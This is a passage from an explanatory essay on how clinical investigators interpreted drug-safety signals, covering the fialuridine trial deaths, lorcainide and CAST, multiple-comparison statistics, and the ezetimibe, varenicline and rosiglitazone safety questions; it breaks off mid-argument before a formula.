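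The refusal denied patients who needed long-term protection against clots a possible alternative to existing drugs. It also left the forecast of 1 in 2,000 untested in ordinary use, so nobody knows how many Americans would have developed liver failure. In February 2006 AstraZeneca dropped its application after a report of serious liver injury in EXTEND, a trial in patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery. It stopped two ongoing trials and switched their patients to other treatments.

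## The "underlying disease" explanation: fialuridine and hepatitis B

Fialuridine was an experimental drug against hepatitis B, a virus that infects the liver. In the summer of 1993 it killed five of the 15 patients in a trial at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and two more survived only because they received liver transplants. In three earlier trials of fialuridine or a closely related drug, ten patients had developed liver or pancreas trouble, and five of them had died. The investigators did not attribute any of these illnesses or deaths to the drug.

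The fialuridine investigators had a better excuse for blaming the underlying disease than Warner-Lambert had with troglitazone, because diabetes rarely destroys the liver and hepatitis B often does. They also could not rely on Hy's law, because it excludes patients with viral hepatitis, which most of their patients had.

### Why sick patients hide a drug's harm

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 5% of the people who take it. Among 20 healthy volunteers, it would cause one case on average, and that case would be alarming because healthy people almost never have liver failure. Among 20 patients with a disease that already causes liver failure in 10% of them, the drug would raise the expected number of cases only from two to three. Even if the drug were harmless, there would be a 32% chance of seeing three or more cases.

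Sick patients also take other medicines, which are further possible causes of any new symptoms. Many people in the early fialuridine trials had HIV and were taking AZT or ddI, two HIV drugs with serious side effects of their own. The trials in patients had no untreated control group and compared only different doses of fialuridine.

### The 1993 trial

Jay Hoofnagle, a leading liver specialist at the NIH, ran the trial, and the drug company Eli Lilly sponsored it. Interferon, the only approved treatment for hepatitis B, worked in about a third of patients, had to be injected, and often made patients feel ill. Patients could drink fialuridine, and in a four-week trial it had sharply reduced the amount of virus in their blood. The virus usually came back after treatment stopped, so Hoofnagle planned to treat patients for 24 weeks, at either 0.10 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day.

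The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent study that the US health secretary commissioned, gives the fullest account of what happened. Ten patients who had taken fialuridine in the four-week trial started between 23 March and 21 April 1993, and five more started in June. The first ten reported fairly mild side effects for eight weeks. By early June they had more nausea, vomiting and cramps, and three soon stopped taking the drug. The investigators met Lilly on 22 June and decided to continue for another week because virus levels had fallen in all ten patients and become undetectable in six.

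On 25 June, one of the three who had stopped arrived at an emergency room in shock, 17 days after his last dose. His liver and kidneys were failing, and he had lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The NIH halted the trial the next day and examined all 15 patients within days. Seven of the first ten developed liver failure even though they had stopped the drug. One man had no new complaints and good liver function on 26 June but died on 16 July. None of the five patients who had taken fialuridine for less than a month fell ill.

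### Why the damage came late

Fialuridine closely resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, so the virus takes up the drug by mistake when it copies its DNA. The faulty copy cannot be copied again. Thompson's *The Cure that Killed* explains how the drug probably harmed patients in the same way. Mitochondria, the structures that produce most of a cell's energy, have their own DNA, and the enzyme that copies it takes up drugs of this kind more readily than the enzymes that copy DNA in the cell's nucleus. A cell with too few working mitochondria has to make energy in another way, which produces lactic acid.

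A liver cell has hundreds of mitochondria and can lose many before it fails, which would account for the delay. Yung-Chi Cheng, a Yale pharmacologist, suggested that patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking fialuridine because the drug can be built into the middle of a DNA chain, where the cell cannot remove it. Most similar drugs end the chain they join, and the cell can clip them off.

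The doses fit this account. One man took 1,353 mg over four weeks in the earlier trial with only mild side effects, while a woman in the 1993 trial died after taking 551 mg over at least nine weeks. The man also died after a longer course in 1993. Two patients are weak evidence, but time on the drug seems to have mattered more than the total amount.

Fialuridine also stayed in the body longer than researchers first thought. Early measurements suggested that the amount in the blood halved every one to four hours, but a more sensitive test in June 1993 gave a half-life of 29 hours. With three doses a day and a constant half-life, a drug with a four-hour half-life builds up to about 1.3 times the level after one dose, while a drug with a 29-hour half-life builds up to nearly six times that level.

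Reviewers disagreed about whether the investigators could have expected damage to mitochondria. Cheng had reported in 1989 that a related drug could cause such damage in cell cultures, and two years later he extended the finding to five more. Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group, argued that this should have alerted the investigators. An NIH panel that reviewed the trials thought too little was known to change the trial's design. The FDA and the Institute of Medicine both thought animal studies had given no clear warning, although Public Citizen pointed to raised liver enzymes in some monkeys.

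### When a warning looks like a cure

In hepatitis B, a rise in ALT, the liver enzyme that also rose in the troglitazone trials, can be a good sign. The virus does much of its harm through the immune system, which attacks infected liver cells. When the immune system clears the virus, it destroys many infected cells at once, and ALT rises. This event, called a flare, often occurs in patients who clear the virus without treatment and in patients who respond to interferon. Hoofnagle was one of the first to describe it.

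In the four-week trial, the virus became undetectable in nine of 24 patients. ALT rose in eight of those nine as the virus fell, then returned to normal or nearly normal in all of them. The investigators counted the rises as a sign of success. For the 1993 trial, they wrote rules for reducing the dose after nausea, muscle aches or a fall in blood cells. After what the Institute of Medicine calls intense discussion with the sponsors and the FDA, they left ALT out of these rules because they did not want to stop the drug in patients who were getting better.

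Falling virus levels were a poor test of this explanation. Fialuridine stops the virus from copying itself, so levels should fall whether or not the immune system is clearing the virus. A drug that suppressed the virus and poisoned the liver would produce the same pattern. A better test was to look at people without hepatitis B, who cannot have a flare.

Some of that evidence existed. According to Public Citizen, ALT or a similar liver enzyme at least tripled in five of 12 patients in the first trial, only one of whom had hepatitis B. But those patients had HIV and another virus that can inflame the liver, and many took other drugs. In the next trial, the enzyme rises in patients without hepatitis B were mostly very modest.

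Underlying liver disease was a less likely explanation for raised ALT in healthy volunteers. In March 1993 Lilly gave 16 of them a few small doses of fialuridine to compare a syrup with tablets. After two 5 mg doses, one man's ALT had quadrupled and was still rising. Lilly took him off the drug, and his ALT returned to normal after five weeks. A second volunteer's ALT rose three- to fivefold, then fell back even though he took three more doses.

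Public Citizen said that Lilly should have stopped the NIH trial then. It accused the company of covering up the result and of not reporting the first volunteer's case to the FDA until 27 July, after three of the five deaths. The Institute of Medicine replied that neither man had symptoms, and that each had received only 10 mg by the time his enzymes rose, when patients had apparently tolerated 100 to more than 1,000 mg. Two cases in 16 were good evidence that fialuridine could raise ALT without any virus to clear, but much weaker evidence that it could cause liver failure. The second man's recovery while still on the drug looked like adaptation.

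ALT hardly rose in the fatal cases, which complicates the matter further. In the seven patients with severe toxicity, it rose on average to less than twice its starting level, while bilirubin went from normal to more than ten times normal. A rule to stop treatment when ALT tripled would have caught one of the seven. Another patient, who survived, had blood tests that looked like a complete success. His ALT fell from about 360 to under 50 units and the virus disappeared for good, but a biopsy showed the fatty droplets in liver cells that are typical of fialuridine poisoning.

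The flare explanation was probably right about many of the enzyme rises, but it did harm by making liver trouble look like good news. Before June 1993, the investigators did not list liver damage among the drug's possible side effects.

### What the investigators blamed

The first of the earlier trials, in 1989 and 1990, tested 12 people with HIV on FIAC, a drug that the body converts into fialuridine. The second tested fialuridine itself for 14 days in 43 people with HIV, 30 of whom also had hepatitis B. The third was the four-week trial at the NIH, in 24 people with hepatitis B alone.

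An FDA task force later identified ten patients from these trials who had liver or pancreas trouble within about six months of their last dose. The table shows what the investigators thought at the time and what the Institute of Medicine concluded in 1995.

| Patient | Trial | What happened | Blamed at the time | Institute of Medicine's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | FIAC | Liver failure and pancreatitis, died | Existing disease, AZT or an antidepressant | Uncertain |
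| 401 | 14-day | Liver failure 91 days after the last dose, died | Existing disease or newer medicines | Probably not fialuridine |
| 406 | 14-day | Inflammation of the pancreas, died | ddI | Possible, but less likely than ddI |
| 408 | 14-day | Liver failure, died | Long-standing hepatitis B | Probably not fialuridine |
| 409 | 14-day | Inflammation of the pancreas, recovered | ddI | Possible, but less likely than ddI |
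| 4D | Four-week | Liver failure and lactic acidosis, died | Gallbladder surgery | Fialuridine |
| 6B | Four-week | Severe abdominal pain, recovered | No cause found | Too little evidence |
| 1C | Four-week | Abdominal pain | A gallstone | A gallstone |
| 6A | Four-week | ALT rose from 244 to 730 | A flare | More active hepatitis |
| 3B | Four-week | ALT rose from 69 to 934, recovered | A flare | A flare |

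Most of these explanations were sensible on their own. Doctors knew that ddI could inflame the pancreas, and patient 409 improved when he stopped taking it. Surgeons had seen cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, in patient 408 in 1988, years before he took fialuridine. The investigators did not hear of his death until July 1993.

Patient 4D's case was harder to explain. He was 59 and finished his four weeks of fialuridine on 2 September 1992. In October he had nausea, fatigue and stomach discomfort, and his ALT was two to four times its starting level. The doctors thought he was having a flare. *Oclassen Clinical Trial R91-001-10 (NIH Protocol 91-DK-AI-213)*, the chapter on the trial in the Institute of Medicine's review, reports that he also had numb feet and signs of nerve damage. In November he had his gallbladder removed against the NIH doctors' advice, and the surgeon found no stones.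 Fluid then collected in his abdomen, he developed lactic acidosis, and he died on 6 January 1993.

A liver sample taken during surgery, two months after the patient's last dose, looked much like one taken before treatment, but the autopsy showed heavy fat deposits throughout the liver. The investigators reasoned that the cause must have come after the surgical sample, and they suspected the surgery or the anaesthetic.

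That reasoning works only if a drug causes visible damage while the patient is taking it or soon after. The liver sample could not show whether the damage came from surgery or delayed drug toxicity, and the surgery could not explain the earlier symptoms, including the numb feet. Another man in the same trial developed numbness months after his last dose. The investigators attributed this to his past drinking and a similar episode five years earlier. The Institute of Medicine considers it almost certain that fialuridine caused his nerve damage.

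The investigators did take both cases seriously. They added nerve tests to the 1993 trial, described 4D's death in its protocol, and told patients in person that the drug might have caused it, though the written consent form did not mention death. When the patient presented with lactic acidosis in June, they recognised the resemblance to 4D's case and stopped the trial within 12 hours.

### What pooling the trials would have shown

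Judging deaths one at a time, however carefully, can miss a serious chance that the drug caused at least one of them. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure, for each of the five deaths in the table, that the drug was not responsible. If the five judgements were independent, the chance that the drug caused none of the deaths would be only 33% (0.8^5). They aren't fully independent, because a drug that killed one patient is more likely to have killed another, so the true figure would lie between 33% and 80%.

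Nobody combined the data before the 1993 trial. Public Citizen gives the share of patients in each trial whose enzymes at least tripled, and the counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Trial | Patients | Enzymes at least tripled | Liver or pancreas trouble on the task force's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIAC | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 14-day | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| Four-week | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 79 | 18 | 10 |

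The Institute of Medicine counts 24 patients whose liver enzymes tripled, though this may include patients who had other problems. The rises were common by either count, but without a control group nobody could tell how many to expect from hepatitis B alone.

The Institute of Medicine pooled the data differently. It estimated how many patients would have died without the drug, assuming a yearly death rate of 10 to 20% for those with HIV and 2 to 4% for those with hepatitis B alone. Only the 1993 trial produced convincing evidence against the drug, and all the deaths in that trial came after the investigators had stopped it.

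A rough calculation supports that conclusion, though not very firmly. These rates predict 2.75 to 5.5 deaths over six months among the 55 patients in the first two trials, and seven died within about that time. The chance of seven or more deaths is 31% at the higher rate but 2% at the lower one, so the result depends on a death rate that nobody knew well. In the four-week trial, the chance of one death among 24 patients was 21 to 38%. The chance of five deaths among the 15 patients treated in 1993 would have been about 1 in 63,000, even at the higher rate.

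Counting all deaths is a blunt method, however, because it mixes AIDS and pneumonia with liver failure. Another pattern stood out in the 14-day trial. The investigators gave a second course to four of the 14 patients treated at the NIH, because the virus had fallen and then returned. All four had liver or pancreas trouble afterwards, and three of them died. None of the other ten is on the task force's list. If the second course made no difference, the chance that the four cases would all fall among those four patients is:

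1 / C(14, 4) = 1 / 1,001 = 0.1%

The investigators did not know about patient 408's death. Counting only the three cases they knew about, the chance is 4 / C(14, 3), or 1.1%. They knew of all three by August 1992, a month before Hoofnagle wrote the plan for the 1993 trial, in which most patients would get a second course.

This pattern is a reason to look harder, but it is not proof. The investigators had chosen the four patients for retreatment, and people whose virus keeps returning may have worse livers. A second course also left more time for something to go wrong, and the pattern was picked out after the event. The Institute of Medicine found no lactic acidosis and none of the typical fat deposits in these four cases, and even with hindsight it doubted that fialuridine had killed the three who died. But a reviewer who had seen the four cases side by side in 1992 would have had a good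 reason to start the next trial with one or two patients instead of ten.

### Three reviews

The FDA's task force reported in November 1993 that the investigators and sponsors had not attributed any of the ten cases to the drug, and it listed the reasons. Nobody had written down in advance how many deaths or enzyme rises to expect. The illnesses looked like the disease or like side effects of other drugs, and because they came late, something more recent always seemed a more likely cause. The investigators had considered each case separately, since the rules did not require sponsors to analyse them together. The task force wanted sponsors to assume that the drug had caused every serious event, and then try to disprove it.

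In May 1994 the FDA sent warning letters to the investigators and companies. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reported that the agency accused them of breaking reporting and protocol rules, and believed that following the rules could have led to more caution. The Institute of Medicine thought some of the apparent violations came from a change in the visit schedule. NIH doctors had added visits, and nurses had recorded symptoms from them in the patients' charts but not always on the trial's official forms.

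A panel of outside advisers to the NIH reached a very different conclusion that spring, calling the deaths "an unavoidable accident". Its members said they could not see themselves having acted differently. They had reviewed the three fialuridine trials at the NIH but not the FIAC trial, and they lacked information that only the FDA held. The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed all the trials, largely agreed with the panel in March 1995 and found no negligence by the investigators or the sponsors.

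The reviewers disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The task force asked what data people had and what they would have seen if they had analysed them differently. It said it was not trying to establish whether anyone could have predicted the deaths. The NIH panel and the Institute of Medicine asked whether competent people had acted reasonably on what they knew. A group can act reasonably in every case while its procedure hides a pattern.

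They also disagreed about facts. The task force treated a tripling of liver enzymes as a sign of damage by the drug. The Institute of Medicine answered that enzymes hardly rose in the patients who died, so stopping the trial because of earlier rises would have been right only by accident. It also objected that measuring a rise as a multiple of the starting level exaggerates changes in patients who start low. The evidence favours the Institute on this point but is less clear on the earlier deaths. The task force thought the drug might have caused all five, while the Institute was confident only about 4D.

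The task force's most divisive proposal was to assume the worst. The Institute of Medicine warned that most approved drugs for serious diseases would look terrible if doctors blamed them for everything that happened to patients in the next six months. Companies might abandon useful drugs for cancer or AIDS. This is a strong objection to treating the worst case as the truth, but a weaker one to calculating it alongside other estimates, which takes little work and would have shown the four retreated patients together.

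The Institute accepted much of the rest. It wanted sponsors to report serious events cumulatively, including those they did not blame on the drug, and trial plans to state in advance how investigators would tell a side effect from a change in the disease. It also recommended independent safety monitoring, especially where doctors could mistake a side effect for the disease getting worse or for the treatment working. But it doubted that any of this would have saved the 1993 patients, and noted that the investigators had already monitored them closely.

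Both the NIH panel and the Institute recommended enrolling patients gradually in long trials. The first ten patients had joined within a month because the doctors already knew them from the earlier trial. As a result, all ten had taken fialuridine for at least nine weeks when the first patient's liver failed. The Institute estimated that admitting a quarter of the planned group each month would have shortened exposure by about a month for half of the patients who were poisoned.

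## The "chance" explanation, and alarms that proved false

Doctors in the fialuridine trials could name another cause for almost every death, but investigators who blame chance don't have to name one. They can correctly point out that deaths often fall unevenly between small groups of patients. Counting more patients is how to check whether chance is the explanation. Nobody did this after a small trial of the heart drug lorcainide. After a cancer scare over the cholesterol drug ezetimibe, researchers proposed it straight away, and the excess of cancers disappeared in the larger count.

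### Lorcainide

After a heart attack the heart often beats irregularly, and these arrhythmias can come before an early death. Around 1980, heart specialists therefore expected drugs that suppress arrhythmias to save lives. John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, and his colleagues tested one of these drugs, lorcainide. He described the work in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an article for the James Lind Library, which covers the history of testing treatments.

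The team gave patients lorcainide or placebo within an hour of admission and continued treatment for six weeks. They thought about 100 patients would be enough to show an effect on arrhythmias, and knew this was too few to show an effect on survival. Lorcainide did suppress arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients on it died, against 1 of the 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of trial methods that re-examined the team's paper, reports the same counts. McGauran and colleagues report 49 patients on lorcainide, which doesn't materially change the result.

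If lorcainide made no difference to survival, the same ten patients would have died whichever treatment they received. The chance that nine or more of them would be in the lorcainide group is:

[C(48, 9) × C(47, 1) + C(48, 10)] / C(95, 10) = 0.8%

Adding the equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives 1.5%. The relative risk is 8.8, with an interval from about 1.2 to 67. The result is roughly eight times as probable if lorcainide doubles the risk of death as if it is harmless. A doctor who initially saw a one-in-ten chance that the drug doubled the risk would therefore have ended near even odds.

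Hampton's team was not particularly worried, because the overall death rate of about 10% was what they had expected and they saw no pattern in the causes of death. But that rate combined 19% in the drug arm with 2% in the placebo arm, so it couldn't show whether the arms differed. The placebo group had probably been lucky as well, so the true relative risk was almost certainly well below 8.8. That casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

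The team also had not named death as an outcome in advance, and researchers are supposed to treat an unplanned difference as a hypothesis for further trials. The team took this rule as permission to ignore the deaths, but under the same rule they should have tested the difference in another trial. That trial need not have been enormous, since about 200 patients in each arm give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to 20%.

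The team treated the arrhythmia results more generously. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, that difference and the difference in deaths both have a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in a hundred. The investigators concluded from the arrhythmia results that lorcainide worked, but they did not test the difference in deaths for significance. The drug probably did suppress arrhythmias, since arrhythmia was the planned outcome and five of the 48 arrhythmia comparisons passed the 1% level, when chance would produce about 0.5 on average. However, the six-week figure left out the nine patients who had died.

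*The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals immediately rejected the paper. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, the team moved on to clot-dissolving drugs, and everyone forgot about the trial until somebody mentioned it at a coffee break in 1993. The team then put the words "publication bias" in the title, and a journal published the paper.

### CAST

Meanwhile, doctors used related drugs widely through the 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two drugs of lorcainide's class, encainide and flecainide, in people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their arrhythmia, so the treatment had seemed to work for everyone in the comparison.

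The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
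| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The relative risk of death was 2.4, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.7, and the drugs caused about 48 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients. If the drugs had been harmless, the chance of so many of the 89 deaths occurring in the treated group would have been about 1 in 10,000. Deaths that doctors attributed to other heart causes also rose, so Hampton's team could easily have missed the harm by looking for a pattern in the causes of ten deaths.

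CAST doesn't prove that lorcainide killed anyone, since it tested different drugs and started them later after the heart attack. Hampton thinks nobody can know, but that an effect of the drug now seems likely. He also argues that publishing the lorcainide trial would have strengthened two reviews of the older anti-arrhythmic lidocaine. The first, in 1988, pooled 14 trials and found the odds of early death about a third higher on treatment, with a confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. The second, a year later, found a significant increase in deaths across eight hospital trials.

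Hampton thinks that pooling the earlier trials as they appeared could have helped prevent tens of thousands of early deaths. That depends on whether doctors would have listened. McGauran and colleagues note that as early as 1983 researchers were publishing doubts about whether drugs of this class worked, and doctors kept prescribing them. One more small trial might not have changed that, but doctors would have found it hard to interpret nine deaths against one as a mere lack of benefit.

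### How many differences chance produces

Hampton's rule exists because trials record many kinds of adverse event. With 100 kinds and a 5% significance threshold, a harmless drug will show about five significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The table gives the same figures for shorter lists, assuming the event types are independent.

| Event types compared | Significant differences expected from chance | Chance of at least one | Stricter threshold (5% divided by number of types) |
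|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 43 | 2.2 | 89% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 0.05% |

In practice the number is slightly below five, because some events are too rare to reach significance. If only five patients in the whole trial have an event, the chance that all five are in the same arm is 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold.

The SHARP trial compared a cholesterol-lowering drug combination with placebo in 9,270 people with kidney disease. *Effect on non-vascular outcomes of lowering LDL cholesterol* (Reith, Staplin and colleagues, 2017) reported 43 comparisons of serious events outside the heart and blood vessels, and three had p-values below 0.05. If the drugs were harmless and the comparisons independent, the chance of three or more such results would be about 36%. The results also pointed in different directions, so a biased reader could have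 picked out either a harm or a benefit. Patients on the drugs had more hormonal disorders (237 against 195), but less non-gallstone pancreatitis (12 against 27) and fewer complications with their dialysis access.

The usual remedy is the stricter threshold in the table's last column, but using it can mean dismissing real harms. In VIGOR, 20 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks. A split at least that uneven in either direction would arise by chance 0.15% of the time, which is too high to pass the threshold for 100 event types, or even for 43. But researchers had named heart attacks as a possible danger of rofecoxib before VIGOR ended, so there was no reason to treat them as one entry in a long list. Deaths in the lorcainide trial should also have been exempt from the stricter threshold, because doctors were giving such drugs to prevent death.

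### Ezetimibe and cancer

Ezetimibe lowers cholesterol by blocking its absorption from the gut. Vytorin combines it with the statin simvastatin. The SEAS trial compared Vytorin with placebo in 1,873 people with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Vytorin did not lower their overall cardiovascular risk. Over about five years, cancer and cancer deaths were both more common among patients taking Vytorin than among those taking placebo.

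A long list of adverse events tends to produce surprises like this, but a real link to cancer was not absurd. FDA's *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review of Ezetimibe/Simvastatin* (2008) mentions a pooled analysis of statin trials in which patients with lower cholesterol had more cancer. But in the Heart Protection Study, which gave 20,000 people simvastatin or placebo for up to five years, 7.9% of those on simvastatin developed cancer, against 7.8% on placebo. Simvastatin was therefore an unlikely cause. Ezetimibe had been on the market only since 2002 and had no comparable record.

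On 21 July 2008 CTSU, a trials unit at the University of Oxford, treated the SEAS result as a hypothesis in *Independent analyses of the SEAS, SHARP and IMPROVE-IT studies of ezetimibe* (2008). It looked for the same excess of cancers in SHARP and IMPROVE-IT, two large trials that were already running. By the time they finished, they had about 14 times as many patients as SEAS. If ezetimibe caused cancer, both should have shown it. A month later the FDA announced that interim data from the two trials showed no increased risk of cancer, and it advised patients not to stop taking Vytorin.

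The leader of SEAS thought that chance was the most likely explanation. But in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials* (2008), an editorial that accompanied the SEAS paper, the statistician Thomas Fleming noted that cancer deaths in the interim data were 34% higher among patients on the combination, as CancerNetwork reported. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist, told MDedge that the concern was "hard to dismiss", and that patients who could get by on a statin alone should do so. That was sensible advice in 2008, because patients had little to lose by following it and nobody had yet shown that adding ezetimibe prevented heart attacks.

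The FDA finished its review in December 2009. It found no proof that Vytorin caused cancer, but said the long-term data on ezetimibe were not enough to rule it out, according to the newspaper site HeraldNet.

The final results supported the Oxford prediction. SHARP found no significant excess of cancer. IMPROVE-IT tested ezetimibe more directly, because all 17,708 patients took simvastatin and only half also took ezetimibe. *Prospective Evaluation of Malignancy in 17,708 Patients Randomized to Ezetimibe Versus Placebo* (Giugliano, Gencer and colleagues, 2020) reported that 10.2% of patients on ezetimibe had developed cancer after seven years, against 10.3% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.14). For cancer deaths it was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.23), an interval that excludes the 34% increase that had worried Fleming.

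Danish-led investigators also used registries to follow 1,194 SEAS patients with no history of cancer for 21 months after the trial, HealthDay reported. They found 12 new cancers among those who had taken Vytorin and 22 among those who had taken placebo. The difference could easily be chance, and patients had by then finished their trial treatment, but the results do not suggest a delayed rise in cancers.

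*Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*, a 2015 analysis, still reported a trend towards more cancer on ezetimibe across its pooled trials. A pool that includes SEAS partly repeats the original signal, so the Oxford unit wanted to look at the other two trials separately. Neither IMPROVE-IT nor SHARP can rule out a cancer that takes 15 years to appear.

### Varenicline and psychiatric side effects

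Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it reached the market, doctors and patients reported depression, agitation and suicidal thoughts among people taking it. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on varenicline and on bupropion, another drug for quitting smoking. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, points out that the clinical trials had not shown these problems and that the FDA was responding mainly to case reports.

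Case reports are a poor guide here, because people who give up nicotine often become irritable and low whether or not they take a drug. Only a comparison with other people who are trying to quit can separate the drug's effect from withdrawal. The existing trials could not settle whether varenicline affects the rarest and worst outcome, suicide or attempted suicide. A 2015 pooled analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.67, but the confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 8.57, so the data were compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in risk.

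The FDA required the manufacturers to run a trial big enough to answer the question. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and West, 2016) reported the results of that trial, known as EAGLES. It assigned 8,144 smokers, with and without psychiatric disorders, to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. For every 100 smokers, there were 1.07 fewer moderate or severe psychiatric events on varenicline than on patches. The confidence interval ran from 2.21 fewer to 0.08 more, so the largest increase that fits the data is about 1 extra event per 1,250 smokers.

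That is good evidence about events as common as agitation or depression, but much weaker evidence about suicide. Each treatment group had about 2,000 people, so if varenicline caused one suicide in every 10,000 users, the expected number of such suicides in the trial would be 0.2.

The Hospitalist reported that Pfizer and the FDA interpreted the data differently, and that 10 of the 19 voting members of the FDA's advisory panel wanted to remove the boxed warning, 4 wanted to change it and 5 wanted to keep it. The FDA removed it in December 2016 but kept a description of the side effects on the label. According to Potts, writing for a clinicians' website, the FDA stressed that people already being treated for depression, anxiety or schizophrenia were at particular risk.

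### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

Rosiglitazone, sold by GlaxoSmithKline as Avandia, was one of the two diabetes drugs whose better liver safety had helped lead to troglitazone's withdrawal. In 2007 Steven Nissen published a meta-analysis that raised the question of whether rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. It combined many trials, most of them short. Few patients have a heart attack in a short trial, so the pooled total depended on small numbers of events and on how well each trial recorded an outcome it was not designed to study.

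RECORD suited the question better. It followed more than 4,400 patients for over five years and compared rosiglitazone with two older diabetes drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea. Its 2009 results showed no increase in cardiovascular illness or death. But patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and a doctor who knows the treatment may be quicker or slower to refer suspicious chest pain for review. Critics attacked the trial at an FDA advisory meeting in July 2010.

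According to a timeline on an NEJM (2013) blog, the FDA decided on 23 September 2010 to keep rosiglitazone on the market under severe restrictions. It also ordered a fresh review of the events in RECORD and halted TIDE, another trial of the drug. European regulators suspended the drug's marketing the same day. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported that American use eventually fell to a few thousand patients in special programmes.

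For the review, researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute went back to the original data, applied RECORD's own definitions of death, heart attack and stroke, and then repeated the analysis more broadly. Duke Health (2013) announced that they had found no increased cardiovascular risk. An advisory panel voted in June 2013 to ease the restrictions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA lifts some restrictions on diabetes drug Avandia* reports that members generally found the review sound and reassuring. On 25 November the FDA concluded that rosiglitazone did not raise the risk of heart attack compared with metformin and a sulfonylurea, and lifted the prescribing limits.

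The dispute continued, and the remaining doubts are reasonable. Duke's review could reclassify recorded events, but it could not recover heart attacks that nobody had reported. Duke's own team said that the trial's lack of blinding might have affected the outcome, as AJMC noted. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the review, although the FDA had required it, according to Medical Xpress (2013). RECORD also has the same comparator problem as VIGOR, since a drug that does as well as a sulfonylurea is safe for the heart only if the sulfonylurea is.

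Before the 2013 meeting, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, cited "continued uncertainty of the risk" as one reason for holding it (Healio, 2013). *FDA weighs lifting safety restrictions on Avandia* described medical experts as divided after years of debate (Perrone, 2013). A large blinded trial could have told them more, but the FDA had stopped TIDE. Stopping it protected participants from a possible harm but also gave up new evidence about whether the harm existed, and the final judgement rested on a second reading of old data.

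### What an observer could have known at the time

| Drug | Signal | Independent check | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorcainide | 9 deaths against 1, around 1980 | None. CAST tested related drugs and stopped two of them in 1989 | Probably a real harm |
| Ezetimibe | More cancers in SEAS, July 2008 | Interim results from two larger trials within weeks, final results later | False alarm |
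| Varenicline | Case reports, boxed warning in 2009 | EAGLES, 2016 | Boxed warning removed |
| Rosiglitazone | Meta-analysis, 2007 | RECORD, 2009, with a second review of its events in 2013 | Restrictions lifted, some doubt remains |

The people who blamed chance in 1980 and in 2008 could both say that the trial was small for the purpose and that nobody had planned to study the outcome. It would have been hard to tell the two cases apart from that explanation alone. But in July 2008 someone had written down where the excess should reappear if it was real, and data to check this were about to come in. Hampton's team had no trial running that could provide such a check, and did not start one.

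Data to test the cancer signal were available partly by luck, because SHARP and IMPROVE-IT had been set up to find out whether ezetimibe prevented heart attacks and strokes. Without them, a cancer trial of that size would have taken years to organise. New data can test a safety signal only if they come from patients in whom the harm would show. Merck also had data from placebo-controlled trials at hand after VIGOR, but they were falsely reassuring. The patients in those trials took half of VIGOR's dose, whereas the SHARP and IMPROVE-IT patients took ezetimibe at its ordinary dose of 10 mg a day for about five years or more.

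An observer could also have checked what evidence existed before each signal. For ezetimibe, a 20,000-patient trial had already found no sign of the same harm from the other drug in the pill. For lorcainide, doctors in 1980 believed that suppressing arrhythmias saved lives, but no large trial had tested this with deaths as the outcome. Their confidence in the drug rested on that theory, which the deaths in the lorcainide trial contradicted.

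### What false alarms cost patients

Sales of varenicline and bupropion fell sharply after the 2009 warning, according to The Carlat Report, and clinicians avoided the drugs, especially once lawsuits began. If the warning deterred 100,000 smokers from taking a drug, and one in ten of them would have quit only with its help, then 10,000 people continued smoking because of a warning about a danger that EAGLES later did not find, and no database of drug injuries will include them.

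Ezetimibe's sales also fell, but the drug had disappointed in other ways, so the cancer scare may not have been the cause. In SHARP, 28.6% of patients on ezetimibe and simvastatin had a serious vascular event over about five years, against 31.4% on placebo. If 1,000 such patients had stopped both drugs because of the scare, about 28 more would have had a serious vascular event. Stopping only ezetimibe and staying on the statin would have done less harm. Stopping rosiglitazone probably did even less, because pioglitazone, a similar drug, was available.

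Whether to stop a drug on an unproven signal depends on these costs as well as on the probability of harm. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the net number of serious events the drug causes per 1,000 patients if it is, and B the number it prevents if it is not. Stopping does more good than continuing when:

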